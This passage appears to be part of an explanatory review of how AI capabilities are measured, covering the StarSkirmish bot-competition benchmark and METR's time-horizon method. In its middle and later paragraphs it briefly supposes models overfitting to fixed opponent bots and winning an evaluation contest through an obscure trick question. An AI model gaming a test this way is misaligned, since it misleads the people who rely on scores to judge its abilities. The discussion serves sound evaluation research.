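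The September and October scores can't show progress, although they come from the same project. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra for first in September but well behind in October. Between the two versions, McPheeters changed the scoring and the list of opponents, replaced a common harness with each company's own, and raised the reasoning effort from "high" to the highest setting. Any of these changes could have caused Opus's drop. To measure progress, McPheeters would have to keep the test conditions fixed from now on or rerun old models after each change.

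Fixed opponents also allow overfitting, because the models practise against the same bots that later determine their scores, with only the random seeds changed. The strongest predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Practising against the strongest bots may teach a model to write better bots in general, or it may help the model find weaknesses in those seven. McPheeters could distinguish the two by reserving a few human-written bots for the final games.

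StarSkirmish's September scores correlated strongly with four coding benchmarks. In October, their correlation with the Artificial Analysis index was only 0.26, although they still tracked tests of olympiad programming problems and unusual machine learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that companies now tune their models to the most popular benchmarks, while less popular tests still measure the same underlying coding skill.

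That could be right, but the correlation comes from nine models, and its interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. The change of models and harnesses might also explain the drop.

### METR's difficulties and what competition would change

Like AISI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with time horizons, but it usually uses the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

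One difficulty is finding tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Competition would partly remove this difficulty, because an equally strong opponent is always a challenge. If two models both solved all 38 tasks, an organiser could still rank them by having them compete. But knowing that one model beats another 60 percent of the time would not show whether it can run a research project without help.

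Estimating how long the tasks take people is also difficult. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's original analysis ignored failed human attempts and used rough estimates for tasks that nobody had completed. Accounting for failed attempts made the models' time horizons 28 to 47 percent longer, but the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

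Competition between models can be scored without measuring how long humans take on a task, but the unit is less meaningful, since most people understand a four-hour task more easily than a lead of 63 Elo points. Testing models against human-written opponents, such as those in StarSkirmish, restores some of the connection to human ability.

Even task length, measured in hours, is an uneven scale of AI capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that length made little difference to difficulty for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, gaining 100 Elo points against weak reference players may take much less improvement than gaining 100 against strong ones.

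Tasks that depend on judgement are a harder problem. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks that METR added. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

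Competition would help only if the quality of the work determined who won. Two models could each design an evaluation, but someone would still have to decide which was better. If other models decided, their bias toward familiar writing would affect the score. METR could instead have each model design an evaluation to expose weaknesses in its rival, but a model might win by finding an obscure trick question.

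Competition also doesn't make a test resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI with estimates from work inside OpenAI and Google, both at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam did not use horizons that METR measured directly for those models. Naam's explanation is still plausible, since benchmarks favour tasks with a clear success or failure, while real work is messier.

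Most games have the same bias, often more strongly, because they have clear rules and finish quickly. A game could still predict which of two models will do better at work without predicting how much either can do. Researchers could make the contest more realistic by giving two agents the same research project and checking a year later whose findings held up, but each result would then take a year, just as it would when testing one agent alone.
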